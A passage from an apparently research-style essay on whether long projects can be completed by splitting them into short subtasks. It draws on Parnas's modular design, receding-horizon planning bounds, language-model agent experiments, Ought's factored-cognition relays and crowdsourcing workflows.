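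Simple rules often do well on the problems that researchers try. Jinnai and colleagues tested an existing rule of thumb on a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The rule places options at bottlenecks, the spots that lie on the most shortest paths, and it came close to the best possible result, especially when there were few options. Koehler and Hoffmann replaced their exact definition with a quick test that misses some orderings but never reports a false one, and on certain kinds of problem it cut planning time exponentially. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, found that many standard test problems are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. A blind search could both divide larger goals into subgoals and solve them. These results are encouraging, but people wrote the test problems and may tend to write ones that divide easily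 into subtasks.

The hardness proofs make it very unlikely that anyone will find a fast method that picks the best subtasks for every project. But they concern worst cases, and they don't show that the payroll rewrite is one. The company also needs only a workable split, not the smallest one. The proofs apply to people too. An engineer with a ten-year horizon can't solve huge set-cover problems exactly either, yet engineers still finish long projects, so worst-case hardness can't explain why an AI would fail where they succeed. Experienced engineers have a good idea of where a project can usually be split. The proofs do undermine the hope that a short-horizon AI with plenty of computation could find good subtasks for any project by search alone.

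### Splitting a program by what will change

The computer scientist David Parnas suggested how to choose where to divide a program. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

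Parnas thought most programmers would divide the program according to its flowchart, with one module each for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing, plus one to control the others. He preferred to have each module hide a design decision from the others. For example, one module contains the details of how the computer stores the lines, and the other modules can only call it to get a particular character.

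Parnas then listed five decisions that were likely to change. If the programmers stop keeping all the lines in memory at once, or pack the characters differently, they must change every module in the flowchart version but only one in Parnas's. Changing how the program records the shifted lines affects three modules in the flowchart version and one in his. Only a change in the input format is equally easy in both. Parnas's version also has simpler interfaces, so its teams can start working separately much earlier. They need to agree on little more than function names and inputs, while the flowchart teams must first agree on detailed table layouts. Parnas argued from a small example and some classroom projects, and he called it a subjective judgement that his version was easier to understand.

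Parnas's method requires the planner to predict which decisions will change, but the planner can often do this from experience, without long-horizon competence. Tax rates change almost every year, and the payroll program's history will show that programmers have edited them many times. A planner who has never finished a year-long project could still learn from that history to keep the rates in one place. Good splits can also be reused. Parnas reports that his team's division of a translator for a programming language worked for several quite different translator designs, with many of the routines needing only slight changes.

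Predicting is harder when there is no history to read. Even Parnas got it partly wrong in an indexing program that takes a week or two to write, which he was using to show how such programs should be divided. Looking back, he called it a design error that he had specified the order in which the shifting module must list its lines. Nothing else in the program needed that order, and specifying it ruled out a version that produced the lines already sorted.

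## Planning a few steps ahead and replanning

A planner who can't foresee a whole project may still be able to complete it by planning the next few steps, taking the first one, seeing what happens and planning again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves forward as the work does.

### Taking only the first step

Consider a controller that heats an office building. Every hour it runs through the same loop:

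1. Predict the indoor temperature over the next H hours, say 24, for many possible heating schedules.
2. Choose the cheapest schedule that keeps people comfortable.
3. Carry out the first hour of that schedule.
4. Measure the actual temperature, discard the rest of the schedule and start again.

The heating controller can run all winter without planning beyond tomorrow. Most of today's heat will have leaked out by next week, so next week's schedule hardly affects what it should do now.

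Feedback also stops errors from adding up. A walker who starts two degrees off course and never checks will miss a hut 10 kilometres away by about 350 metres. If the walker takes a new bearing on the hut every 100 metres, each stretch drifts by only about 3.5 metres, and the next bearing corrects for it.

Parts of a long project can be planned a few steps at a time. In the first month of the payroll rewrite, nobody needs to know who will test the payslips in month fourteen, and a manager can correct a slipping schedule every week. Detailed early plans may also be worse than later ones. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes agents that revised their plans once, after exploring a website. For plans written in ordinary language, the share that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% after the revision, but the agents completed substantially more of their subgoals.

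### How good the planner's judgement must be

A plan of H steps usually ends partway through the project, so the planner has to judge how good a position that is. In decision theory, the value of a position is the total reward that an ideal planner would collect from there on. Rewards one step later count for slightly less, by a discount factor g. Suppose that the planner predicts each step perfectly, replans after every step, and never misjudges a value by more than e. By a standard result in dynamic programming, its loss compared with an ideal planner is at most

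2 g^H e / (1 − g)

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on learned controllers, gives the one-step version, 2ge / (1 − g). The 2 appears because the planner may overrate a bad position by e and underrate a good one by e. Dividing by 1 − g allows for a mistake like that at every step. Each further step of lookahead replaces a guess with a calculation and moves the guess one step further into the future, where its error is multiplied by g. After H − 1 further steps, the error is g^(H−1) e, and substituting this for e in the one-step formula gives the full bound.

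Suppose the discount factor g is 0.99 and values run from 0 to 100. If the planner's judgement can be off by up to 10 and it looks 10 steps ahead, the formula gives a bound of about 1,800, which guarantees nothing because no planner can lose more than 100. Looking 500 steps ahead lowers the bound to about 13. If the maximum error is 0.1 instead, looking 10 steps ahead is enough for a bound of about 18. At this discount factor, making the judgement ten times more accurate lowers the bound as much as looking about 229 steps further ahead.

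Short lookahead therefore works when the planner can already tell which intermediate positions are good. That judgement then contains some of the long-horizon knowledge that the plan would otherwise need. This helps the case for splitting, because a judgement can be quick to apply and can come from outside the planner, for example from a set of tests or the history of similar programs. But on the Rubik's Cube, the plausible measures of progress that Korf tried were worse than useless, and a planner relying on them would need very deep lookahead.

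The bound describes the worst case, and a planner that never comes near the positions it misjudges may lose nothing. Surprisingly, the bound is lower if the planner carries out all H steps before replanning. The 1 − g in the formula then becomes 1 − g^H, and the bound drops from 18 to about 1.9. Each time the planner replans, it gets another chance to turn towards a position that it overrates. It also sees one step further and may correct an earlier misjudgement, but a worst-case bound doesn't include that benefit. Frequent replanning can also correct for wrong predictions, but both bounds assume there are none. *TD-M(PC)²* quotes a version of the second bound with an extra term for prediction errors.

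### Mistakes that replanning finds too late

In the first week of the payroll rewrite, an engineer has to choose a format for salary data. The program can store each person's current salary, or it can store every past salary with its dates, which takes two days longer to build. The early modules use only the current salary, so a planner looking one month ahead chooses the simpler format. In month three, one department starts using the new program. In month nine, someone begins the module for back pay and finds that it requires each person's salary from last April. By then 27 modules read the salary record. If each takes a day and a half to change, changing them all takes about 40 days, compared with the two days saved in the first week. The program has also overwritten six months of old salaries for the department that already switched.

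Replanning every morning wouldn't have helped, because for nine months every test passed and the plan looked fine. Feedback corrects the heating controller because a cold room is noticeable within the hour. Here, the harm appeared long after the choice that caused it, and some of it was irreversible.

A planner who could see nine months ahead would have avoided this, and so would one who had heard that payroll programs always need past salaries. Hearing that would have given the planner the accurate judgement that the bound requires. Parnas's advice would also have helped, because changing the format takes a few days instead of 40 if only one module depends on how the program stores salaries. A short-sighted planner can protect itself by making choices easy to reverse. Hiding the format wouldn't bring back the overwritten salaries, but a rule against overwriting records would have kept them.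 Anyone can follow such a rule, although writing it probably took long experience.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, proved how much late consequences can cost a planner that looks k steps ahead and counts everything beyond as zero. They imagined a road with a series of forks. At each fork, the two branches look identical for k steps, and then one of them pays a reward. The planner can't tell the branches apart, and a misleading first impression makes it choose the wrong one every time. Over a journey of n steps it misses

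(n − 1) / (k + 1)

rewards, rounded down. Looking nine steps ahead on a journey of 101 steps, it misses all ten. This planner has no judgement at all about what lies past its horizon, so the result doesn't apply to one that has learned which branches tend to pay.

Steady local improvement can also lead to a dead end. Suppose the company measures progress by the number of tests passed, and workers get each failing test to pass by adding a special case. The count rises to 300 out of 400, but then every new special case breaks an old one. To get further, the workers have to rewrite the core of the program, which would bring the count close to zero for a month. A planner that judges each week by the count will never choose the rewrite, for the same reason that subgoals are hard to reach when finishing one means undoing another.

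Finally, the goal itself can change along the way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents, lists typical failures such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and drifting from the goal unnoticed. Replanning can make drift worse if each new plan starts from the previous plan's summary of the goal. A requirement with a 99.5% chance of surviving each daily summary has about an 8% chance of surviving 500 working days. Giving the planner the original wording every time prevents most of this, though it doesn't help with requirements that nobody wrote down. Agents that repeatedly restart from files can easily include the original wording each time.

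Replanning is sometimes too slow. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) compares the time needed to compute a route with how long the route stays valid as the surroundings change. On one map, 0.6% of routes expired before the planner had finished computing them, and on two others about 11% did. An agent that only replans could then wait at the start forever. Language-model agents have a related problem because the text they must reread grows during the task. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this makes replanning slower and its timing less predictable. Delays matter less for the payroll rewrite than for a robot, because code usually stays the same until the programmer changes it.

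### Looking ahead in language-model agents

Wang and colleagues also tested agents on questions whose answers lie several links away in a large network of facts. To find the official language of the country where a novelist was born, for instance, an agent might go from the novelist to a town, then to a country, then to a language, choosing one link at a time. The researchers gave the agent a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer, and varied only how it chose links.

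The step-by-step agent took whichever link had the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial routes, ranked by the sum of their immediate scores. The lookahead agent simulated two steps for each candidate link before choosing. The researchers' method, FLARE, is a form of receding-horizon control. It simulates 16 routes up to three steps deep and has a language model score each route as a whole. It then uses those scores to choose the next link, and replans after taking it.

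| Method | Correct answers | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The first column is for ComplexWebQuestions, the question set with the lowest scores, averaged over four models and two agent designs. The other columns combine three question sets. A trap is a link with a high immediate score that leads somewhere much further from the answer or with no path to it.

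As questions required more steps, accuracy fell quickly for step-by-step choice and beam search, and more slowly for lookahead. The first choice mattered most. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. Beam search kept more routes open, but this didn't help much because it ranked them by the same scores as step-by-step choice, which didn't account for later steps.

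The trap column exaggerates the differences somewhat, because traps by definition have the high immediate scores that the first two methods favor. The "long" routes are also short compared with a project, since most questions in ComplexWebQuestions take two to four links. The agents could also simulate each step perfectly, which isn't possible when rewriting a payroll program.

Within those limits, a little lookahead made up for a weaker model. In five of six comparisons, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did choosing step by step. In the sixth, it trailed by 0.1 percentage points. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones reason at length before they act, so they may already do some of this lookahead unprompted.

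A second test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which some plausible actions make the task impossible to finish. A step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of 200 tasks. It completed 73.5% when it used tree search to make a plan and followed that plan to the end, and 77.8% with FLARE, which replans after every action. Most of the gain came from looking ahead, and with only 200 tasks, the last 4.3 points could easily be chance. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) reached 77.4% with only partial lookahead. Training had apparently given it some of the judgement that FLARE gets from simulation, as the bound would suggest.

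### Replanning inside a single subtask

If one subtask goes wrong, replanning the whole project wastes effort on parts that were fine. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold called Task-Decoupled Planning that avoids this. A supervisor splits the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. For each subtask, a planner writes a short plan and an executor carries it out. Both see only that subtask, the results it depends on, and their own work on it so far. If something unexpected happens, the planner revises only that subtask's plan.

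In one example, an agent planning a trip through Illinois found no return flight from Peoria on the right day. It looked for other transport within the flight subtask, while the search for accommodation continued unaffected.

The researchers compared this scaffold with an agent that chose step by step, one that planned once and never revised, and one that revised a single global plan. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, the new scaffold answered 73% of 100 questions that required combining several Wikipedia pages. The step-by-step agent answered 72%, the agent with a global plan 57%, and the agent that never revised 55%. On simulated science experiments, the new scaffold scored 56 out of 100, the step-by-step agent 58, and the other two 45 and 39. With GPT-4o, the step-by-step agent did better than the new scaffold on the questions but worse on the experiments.

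Revising a global plan did little to improve question answering. With GPT-4o, the agent that revised its plan scored 48%, while the one that never revised scored 61%. Local replanning did better than planning once on both tests and with both models, but it did not clearly beat choosing one step at a time. Its clearest advantage was that it produced 70% to 82% less text than revising a global plan, while also scoring higher.

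The trip-planning tests show that local replanning can miss constraints that span subtasks. For example, a more expensive way home may leave too little money for the hotel. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the scaffold satisfied 32.5% of the hard constraints, more than any other method (the next best satisfied 15%). But only one of its 120 trip plans satisfied every constraint, and with GPT-4o none did. The other methods did hardly better, with three complete successes at most. Keeping repairs inside a subtask works when the subtasks are nearly independent, but someone still has to check the whole plan.

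Li and colleagues' scaffold does include such a check. After each batch of subtasks finishes, the supervisor reviews the remaining ones and can rewrite, add or remove them. The planner for a subtask doesn't need to plan far ahead because the supervisor has a view of the whole task.

### How often to replan

According to *An Efficient Beam Search Algorithm for Active Perception in Mobile Robotics* (2026), a robot can follow the first path without replanning, replan at the end of each path, or replan at every point along the way. More frequent replanning lets the robot use new information sooner but requires more computation.

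For language models, the extra computation may not be the only drawback of frequent replanning. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to plan at every step, every two steps, every four and so on, or never. They ran each version 100 times in a search through a partly hidden network and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In both, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning at every step or never. The researchers suggest that frequent replanning with mediocre plans makes an agent backtrack and switch between subgoals. The same danger makes the bound for replanning at every step much weaker than the bound for finishing each plan.

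*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite result in BabyAI, a simple grid world. Its agent did best when it updated its plan at every step, and updating every five steps lowered the success rate by 14.96%. But the agent had also updated its plan at every step during training, so it had little practice at following an older plan.

The timing of replanning may matter more than the frequency. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), a language-model agent played a cooking game with a partner and could replan in the middle of a job whenever the partner did something it hadn't expected. In one setting, this agent averaged 1,533 points with about two replans per game. Replanning every ten steps gave 1,490 points with 43 replans, and never interrupting a job gave 1,190. Scores varied widely between games, and in another setting replanning every ten steps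 scored higher, 515 to 337. In the layout that forces the players to depend on each other, every version scored close to zero.

Robots also needed fewer planner calls in *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). They averaged at most two calls per task when they replanned only if progress signals indicated a need, compared with 57 to 110 when the planner checked every five steps.

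Replanning when something surprising happens depends on the agent having correct expectations. It would not have saved the payroll company from its salary format, because nothing surprising happened until month nine.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to decide when to replan. It learned faster than a version that never wrote plans, and reached complex goals more consistently. When people wrote its plans, the trained agent completed Crafter by collecting diamonds, which it couldn't do alone. It could carry out a longer project than it could plan, even though it was free to replan whenever it chose.

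## Experiments in which people solve problems in ten-minute pieces

In 2018, the nonprofit Ought organised a relay of programmers much like the one in Greenblatt's definition, except that each programmer had ten minutes instead of a week. Ought wanted to use machine learning to support careful reasoning, but language models were still too weak to do the work, so it ran several trials with people, including this one.

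### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can repeatedly split any cognitive task into self-contained subtasks that take one person about ten minutes each. A cognitive task is one that produces information, such as a proof or a summary. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. For example, people working on pieces of a hard physics problem needn't know that the problem involves physics.

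Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question, but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and can have 100 assistants of its own. With two layers of assistants, there are 10,101 workers and about 2,500 hours of labour, more than a year of full-time work. A third layer brings the total to over 250,000 hours. The open question is whether anyone can use this much labour when nobody thinks about anything for more than 15 minutes.

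These experiments severely test the claim that someone has to see the whole project, because even the planner at the top has only the same few minutes as everyone else and can read the question and some short answers but not the work behind them. If people could solve hard problems this way, premise 3 of the argument against splitting would be false. A failure would prove much less, because splitting could fail with ten-minute pieces and still succeed with eight-hour ones. An AI agent that can work for eight hours has time to read a long design document before it starts.

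### A relay of programmers

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematical insight and a short program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and code, and the chain continued until someone found an answer the website accepted. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

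The relay was easier than the hypothesis requires because every player could see the original puzzle and everything earlier players had left, although they lacked the time to read it.

The volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for about 48 hours in total, and solved four. Those four took 30, 40, 70 and 100 minutes, compared with estimates of 27, 24, 30 and 60 minutes for one person working alone. Across the four, the relay took about 1.7 times as long as the solo estimates.

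That figure leaves out the failures, which took up 44 of the 48 hours. Dividing all 48 hours by the solo time for the four solved puzzles gives a factor of about 20, but this counts the work on the other 36 puzzles as worthless, even though some attempts came close. After 13 turns on a puzzle called A Scoop of Blancmange, the players had an answer that was off by 0.00000001.

In the simple relay model described earlier, where each new player loses a fixed amount of time catching up, a factor of 1.7 means that players spent about four of their ten minutes catching up. Some puzzles took much longer to catch up on. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, which left no time to make progress, however many people joined.

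The same player made the most progress when the notes named a definite next step. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Players began inventing conventions for their notes. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out dead ends so that the next person could see what to skip. On one puzzle, several players used their turns to clean up the document and write out the next steps. Ought lists three habits that seemed to help: using part of a turn to prepare the next player's turn, writing tests for parts of the problem, and keeping a task list that marks which items are ready to start and which are still too vague. All of this is planning, and players with ten minutes each had to give up some of their own progress to do it. They usually needed several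 turns to learn that this was worthwhile.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. They had to count the numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program tracked which digits a number had used so far, but one line recorded the first digit as unused, and that line was still there when the last player finished. Ought thought that this bug had probably contributed to the failure to solve the puzzle, and that the program had become too large and complex for a player to find the bug easily in ten minutes.

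A small test could have exposed the bug. Exactly one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets the conditions, and a program that overlooks the first digit would count none. Someone who understands the puzzle could think of this test without understanding the program. However, someone has to decide to use a turn to check other people's code instead of adding to it.

### Why so few chains finished

Many puzzles didn't get enough turns. Forty-eight hours across 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each. If the relay always took 1.7 times as long as one person, puzzles that take one person 20 to 90 minutes would need 34 to 153 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles had fewer than five ten-minute turns, so each received less than 50 minutes of work. Some of these chains might have succeeded with more people.

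Skill also varied, and Ought notes that some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone either. Most players were new to the format and didn't know the people before and after them, so they couldn't be confident that the code they took over was correct.

The remaining failures are more informative about splitting, but they have different causes. When a document had no clear next step, the failure was in planning, because nobody had divided the problem into pieces that a newcomer could pick up. When a document was too long to read in ten minutes, context was lost, because the person who needed the information couldn't get to it in time. The 41-person chain had far more time than one person was likely to need, but it failed at integration because nobody found the bug, a single line that didn't fit with the rest.

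Ought didn't have enough data to say how much each cause mattered. It could have given the same people similar puzzles to solve alone, which would have separated the effect of weak programming skills from the effect of the format. It could also have had a fixed team work on a few puzzles until it solved them, which would have removed the shortage of turns and much of the inexperience.

The organisers called the trial exploratory and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at Project Euler problems than the usual way of working. They wrote "probably" because they hadn't rigorously compared the two. Players might also have become faster as they learned to split problems and coordinate.

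### Trees of questions

Everyone in the relay could see everything. In the same autumn, Ought ran trials that were closer to the hypothesis, using a web application called Mosaic. Each participant saw a single question and could either answer it or break it into subquestions. Other participants answered the subquestions without seeing the rest of the tree of questions, and their answers went to whoever worked on the original question next.

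Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from AI research organisations. In most sessions, the participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, and had about 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, roughly 12 times as long. Since the sessions lasted an hour, the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted.

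The slowdown was much larger than in the relay, partly because the pieces were much shorter. The organisers thought the 90-second limit made people frantic and the problem unnecessarily hard. They came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, over limiting time.

Ought automated part of the planner's job during these trials. It had expected a human manager to decide which piece each person should work on next, but this proved harder than it had thought. Ought was ready to run trials with several people at once only after its developers wrote software to schedule the work, with rules such as finishing subquestions before the questions above them. Participants still decided what to ask.

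Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought that these questions probably hadn't tested the central difficulty of factored cognition.

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to split tasks to asking them to split the checking of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that splitting any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. It also says that checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and that if experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their work in pieces.

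In the new trials, a judge had to decide which of two answers to a question about a music review was honest. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, but could put up to six questions to two experts who had read all of it. One expert was honest and the other was trying to mislead the judge. The experts gave competing answers to each question, and a new judge had to choose between them in the same way.

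These trees also grew large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer to the top-level question. To make the trees possible to finish, Ought changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on one branch to explore and conceded the rest.

Ought had also expected participants to discover good ways of asking questions by playing to win. Most of the methods they found relied on the game's particular rules or on features of music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies for concentrated periods, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. This supports the idea that splitting tasks well is a skill that takes a long time to develop, even when each use of it is short. It also suggests that a short-horizon worker could get around the problem by following a strategy that someone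 else had spent months writing.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In the music trials, judges had to think of good questions as well as assess the answers. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a simpler trial in which judges only had to assess an argument. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

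Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. The argument passed only if the judges accepted every step. People who had seen the whole review did the planning, and the trial tested whether others could check the steps without seeing it.

Of the 49 arguments with subclaims, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. Each argument had about four steps, and at least four judges assessed each step. At the most favourable settings, the judges accepted ten of the true claims and only one of the false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance, so the steps carried useful information.

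But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data. The settings passed a step only if practically every judge gave it more than about a 23% chance, so one very sceptical judge could make a whole argument fail. Under a more ordinary rule, which passed a step if about three-quarters of its judges rated it above 50%, nine false claims passed and twelve true ones failed. The choice of rule mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same steps, even in arguments with only one to five steps. Arguments with subclaims also did not clearly do better than those that went straight from quotations to the main claim.

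Most of the mistakes came from dividing the evidence into short quotations. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The full review makes it clear that they are older and that one is a college graduate, but the second expert could reply only with short quotations, and no single one was enough to correct the impression.

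In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing for part of the claim. Missing evidence is hard to spot when looking at a single step, and the second expert couldn't point it out with a quote. In eight of the twelve true claims that failed, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as when a paragraph makes a film sound good although no sentence in it says so.

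So an expert who had seen the whole review could still split the argument badly. Ought also warns that the trial is weak evidence about arguments in general, because its own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a short argument.

### Whether bigger trees would help

The film-review trial was the last one with people that Ought reported, and the trials ended without a clear answer to the hypothesis. Ought turned to forecasting, and then to Elicit, an assistant that uses language models to find and summarise research papers. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit as a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff.

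Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder, had defended keeping the trials small. Their purpose was to improve the set-up, which changed from week to week, and he thought it would have been a mistake to stop at any earlier point to run a larger version. One could reply to the poor results that a much larger tree might have succeeded, since the thought experiment has thousands of assistants and Ought had a few dozen people.

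In one sense, a large enough tree can solve anything that a computer can. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a question-answering program to carry out any calculation in a simple but fully general programming language. Once a person had answered the questions for two small examples, the program could do every later calculation automatically. No step required understanding the whole calculation. But someone has to write the calculation first, and for most long projects that is the hard part. Stuhlmüller later said that his own examples of splitting involved a bit of sleight of hand. They broke particular questions into smaller ones, but problems far beyond the person at the top would need general procedures for learning and reasoning, which seemed harder to get right.

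Larger trees also need more reliable workers. If judges accept a valid step 90% of the time, a valid argument of four steps passes about 66% of the time, and one with 100 steps passes about once in 38,000 attempts. Voting can fix this if mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time and 21 of them vote on every step, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, and a valid 100-step argument passes about 91% of the time. This takes 21 times the labour. But the judges of film reviews often overlooked the same gap in the same step, so adding more judges who see only that step wouldn't help much.

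The reply about size is also hard to refute, since someone can always propose a larger tree than the last one that failed. It would be more convincing if performance had improved steadily as trees grew. Ought looked for this improvement between its shallow and deeper arguments, but the results didn't clearly show it. The two sizes may have been too similar to reveal it.

### Trained people and AI workers

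Untrained people have done well in another relay, so inexperience may help explain the earlier relay's poor results, but it doesn't always prevent success. In Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, 80 people formed ten chains of eight and played ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and then edited a message for the next player. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. When one player did badly, the useful advice usually stayed in the message and the next player recovered.

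This may be because people could check advice faster in the games than in the programming puzzles. If the message says to pick up the key before going to the door, the next player finds out almost immediately whether that is right, whereas someone working on a counting program gets no such warning of a bug. Players also earned a bonus if the next person did well, so they had a reason to write helpful messages. A game needs only a few sentences of advice as well, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six over eight players.

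Language models have since replaced people in such trials, with mixed results. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), Ought used them for tasks such as describing the placebo used in a medical trial, given the paper about it. The first version of the program found the most relevant section of the paper and then extracted an answer. When that failed, a developer looked at which step had gone wrong and split it further, for example by listing the paper's experiments before asking about each one's placebo. Accuracy on the placebo task rose from 25% to 65%, and on two other tasks from 53% to 70% and from 38% to 69%. The models had become good enough at the individual steps for splitting to improve accuracy, but a person planned the steps and revised them with access to the correct answers.

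*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) is a closer parallel to the relay. It tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one version, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. Such a note could hold all the rules, since agents that received one from the game's designer scored close to the maximum.

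All six models did worse in the relay. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent after four lives, and for the other two the chain was even slower. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in 82% of the later lives when it kept its memory and in 65% when it relied on notes. Better models didn't remove the problem, although the two strongest lost the smallest share of what they had learned.

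Liu also separated causes that Ought's relay had mixed together, concentrating on the games where each model lost most. Changing the agent caused no loss, since a newcomer with the complete record of earlier lives did as well as an agent that had lived through them. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from only the previous note and a single life. When the writer could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss. A writer who has seen one life can't record a rule that only becomes apparent after several, and the observations that would reveal it disappear when nobody passes them on.

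Asking one of these models for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not help, because the note contained no evidence from which to work out the missing rule. Ought's players had found similar conventions useful for finding a next step in a long document, but they could always reread the original code and notes.

This partly answers Ruthenis's worry that a worker must know in advance which information to keep, at least when the whole record is short enough to reread before writing each note, as it was in these games. The record of a year-long project would be far too long to reread each time.

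Real software also preserves more of the earlier work than a short note does. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, and measures the extra effort a successor needs because the handover was inadequate, such as inspecting the same files again or repeating tests. According to Liu's summary of the results, notes and records reduced the successor's work but had a smaller effect on how often it solved the task. The successor could work out much of what it needed from the code, which was still there, but this took more time.

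## Experiments in which crowd workers plan the work themselves

In Ought's relay, every player had to plan as well as program, so weak planning and weak programming were hard to tell apart. Paid crowd work makes them easier to separate. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for small payments, a worker typically spends a few minutes on a job and may never see the project again. If such a crowd finishes a long piece of work, it does so without any one worker keeping all of it in mind. The researcher can also assign the planning to the workers, to the requester (the person paying for the work), or to a programmer who fixes every step before the first worker arrives.

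### Letting the crowd split the request

Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012), in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, left the planning to the workers. Their software, Turkomatic, takes a request in ordinary language and puts it through a loop:

1. Price: a worker judges whether the task is simple enough for one person to do for the small payment on offer.
2. Divide: if it isn't, a worker splits it into simpler tasks, and each of those goes back to step 1.
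3. Solve: if it is, a worker does it.
4. Merge: when all the pieces of a task are finished, a worker combines them.

The loop is the same for every request, so any knowledge of how to split a particular one has to come from the workers.

The researchers tried more than twenty kinds of request. Without supervision, most runs failed. A plan for a road trip grew to 55 subtasks and became circular. Workers answered a request for the chairs of university departments with furniture from IKEA.

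A loop like this can run away even if each worker's decision looks reasonable. Suppose that workers judge a fraction q of all tasks to be too big and split each of those into k pieces. The expected number of tasks is then

1 / (1 − kq)

as long as kq is less than 1. With three pieces per split, that comes to 10 tasks if workers split 30% of them and 100 if they split 33%. At one in three, the expected number is infinite. Normally q should fall from one level to the next, because the pieces are smaller than the task they came from. But it stays high if a piece merely restates the task above it. "Plan the trip" might become "choose the stops", and the next worker might decide that choosing stops requires a plan of the trip. A worker can notice the circle only by looking further up the tree.

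The mistake with the IKEA chairs was simpler. Anyone who knew what the list was for would have caught it in seconds, and explaining that purpose doesn't require long-horizon competence.

The researchers also had several workers propose splits and let others vote on them, which didn't help. As with Ought's film-review judges, many of the workers may have made the same mistake. Copies of a language model could be even more likely to share mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on crowd workflows and on chains of calls to language models in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023). They concluded that random variation in a model's answers is a poor substitute for the differences between people, and that designers have to allow for models' limited ability to check their own work. Their evidence comes from models from 2023 and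 earlier.

Turkomatic worked much better with experienced workers, five of whom finished three tasks with at most one intervention from the requester. Ordinary workers also did better when the requester intervened.

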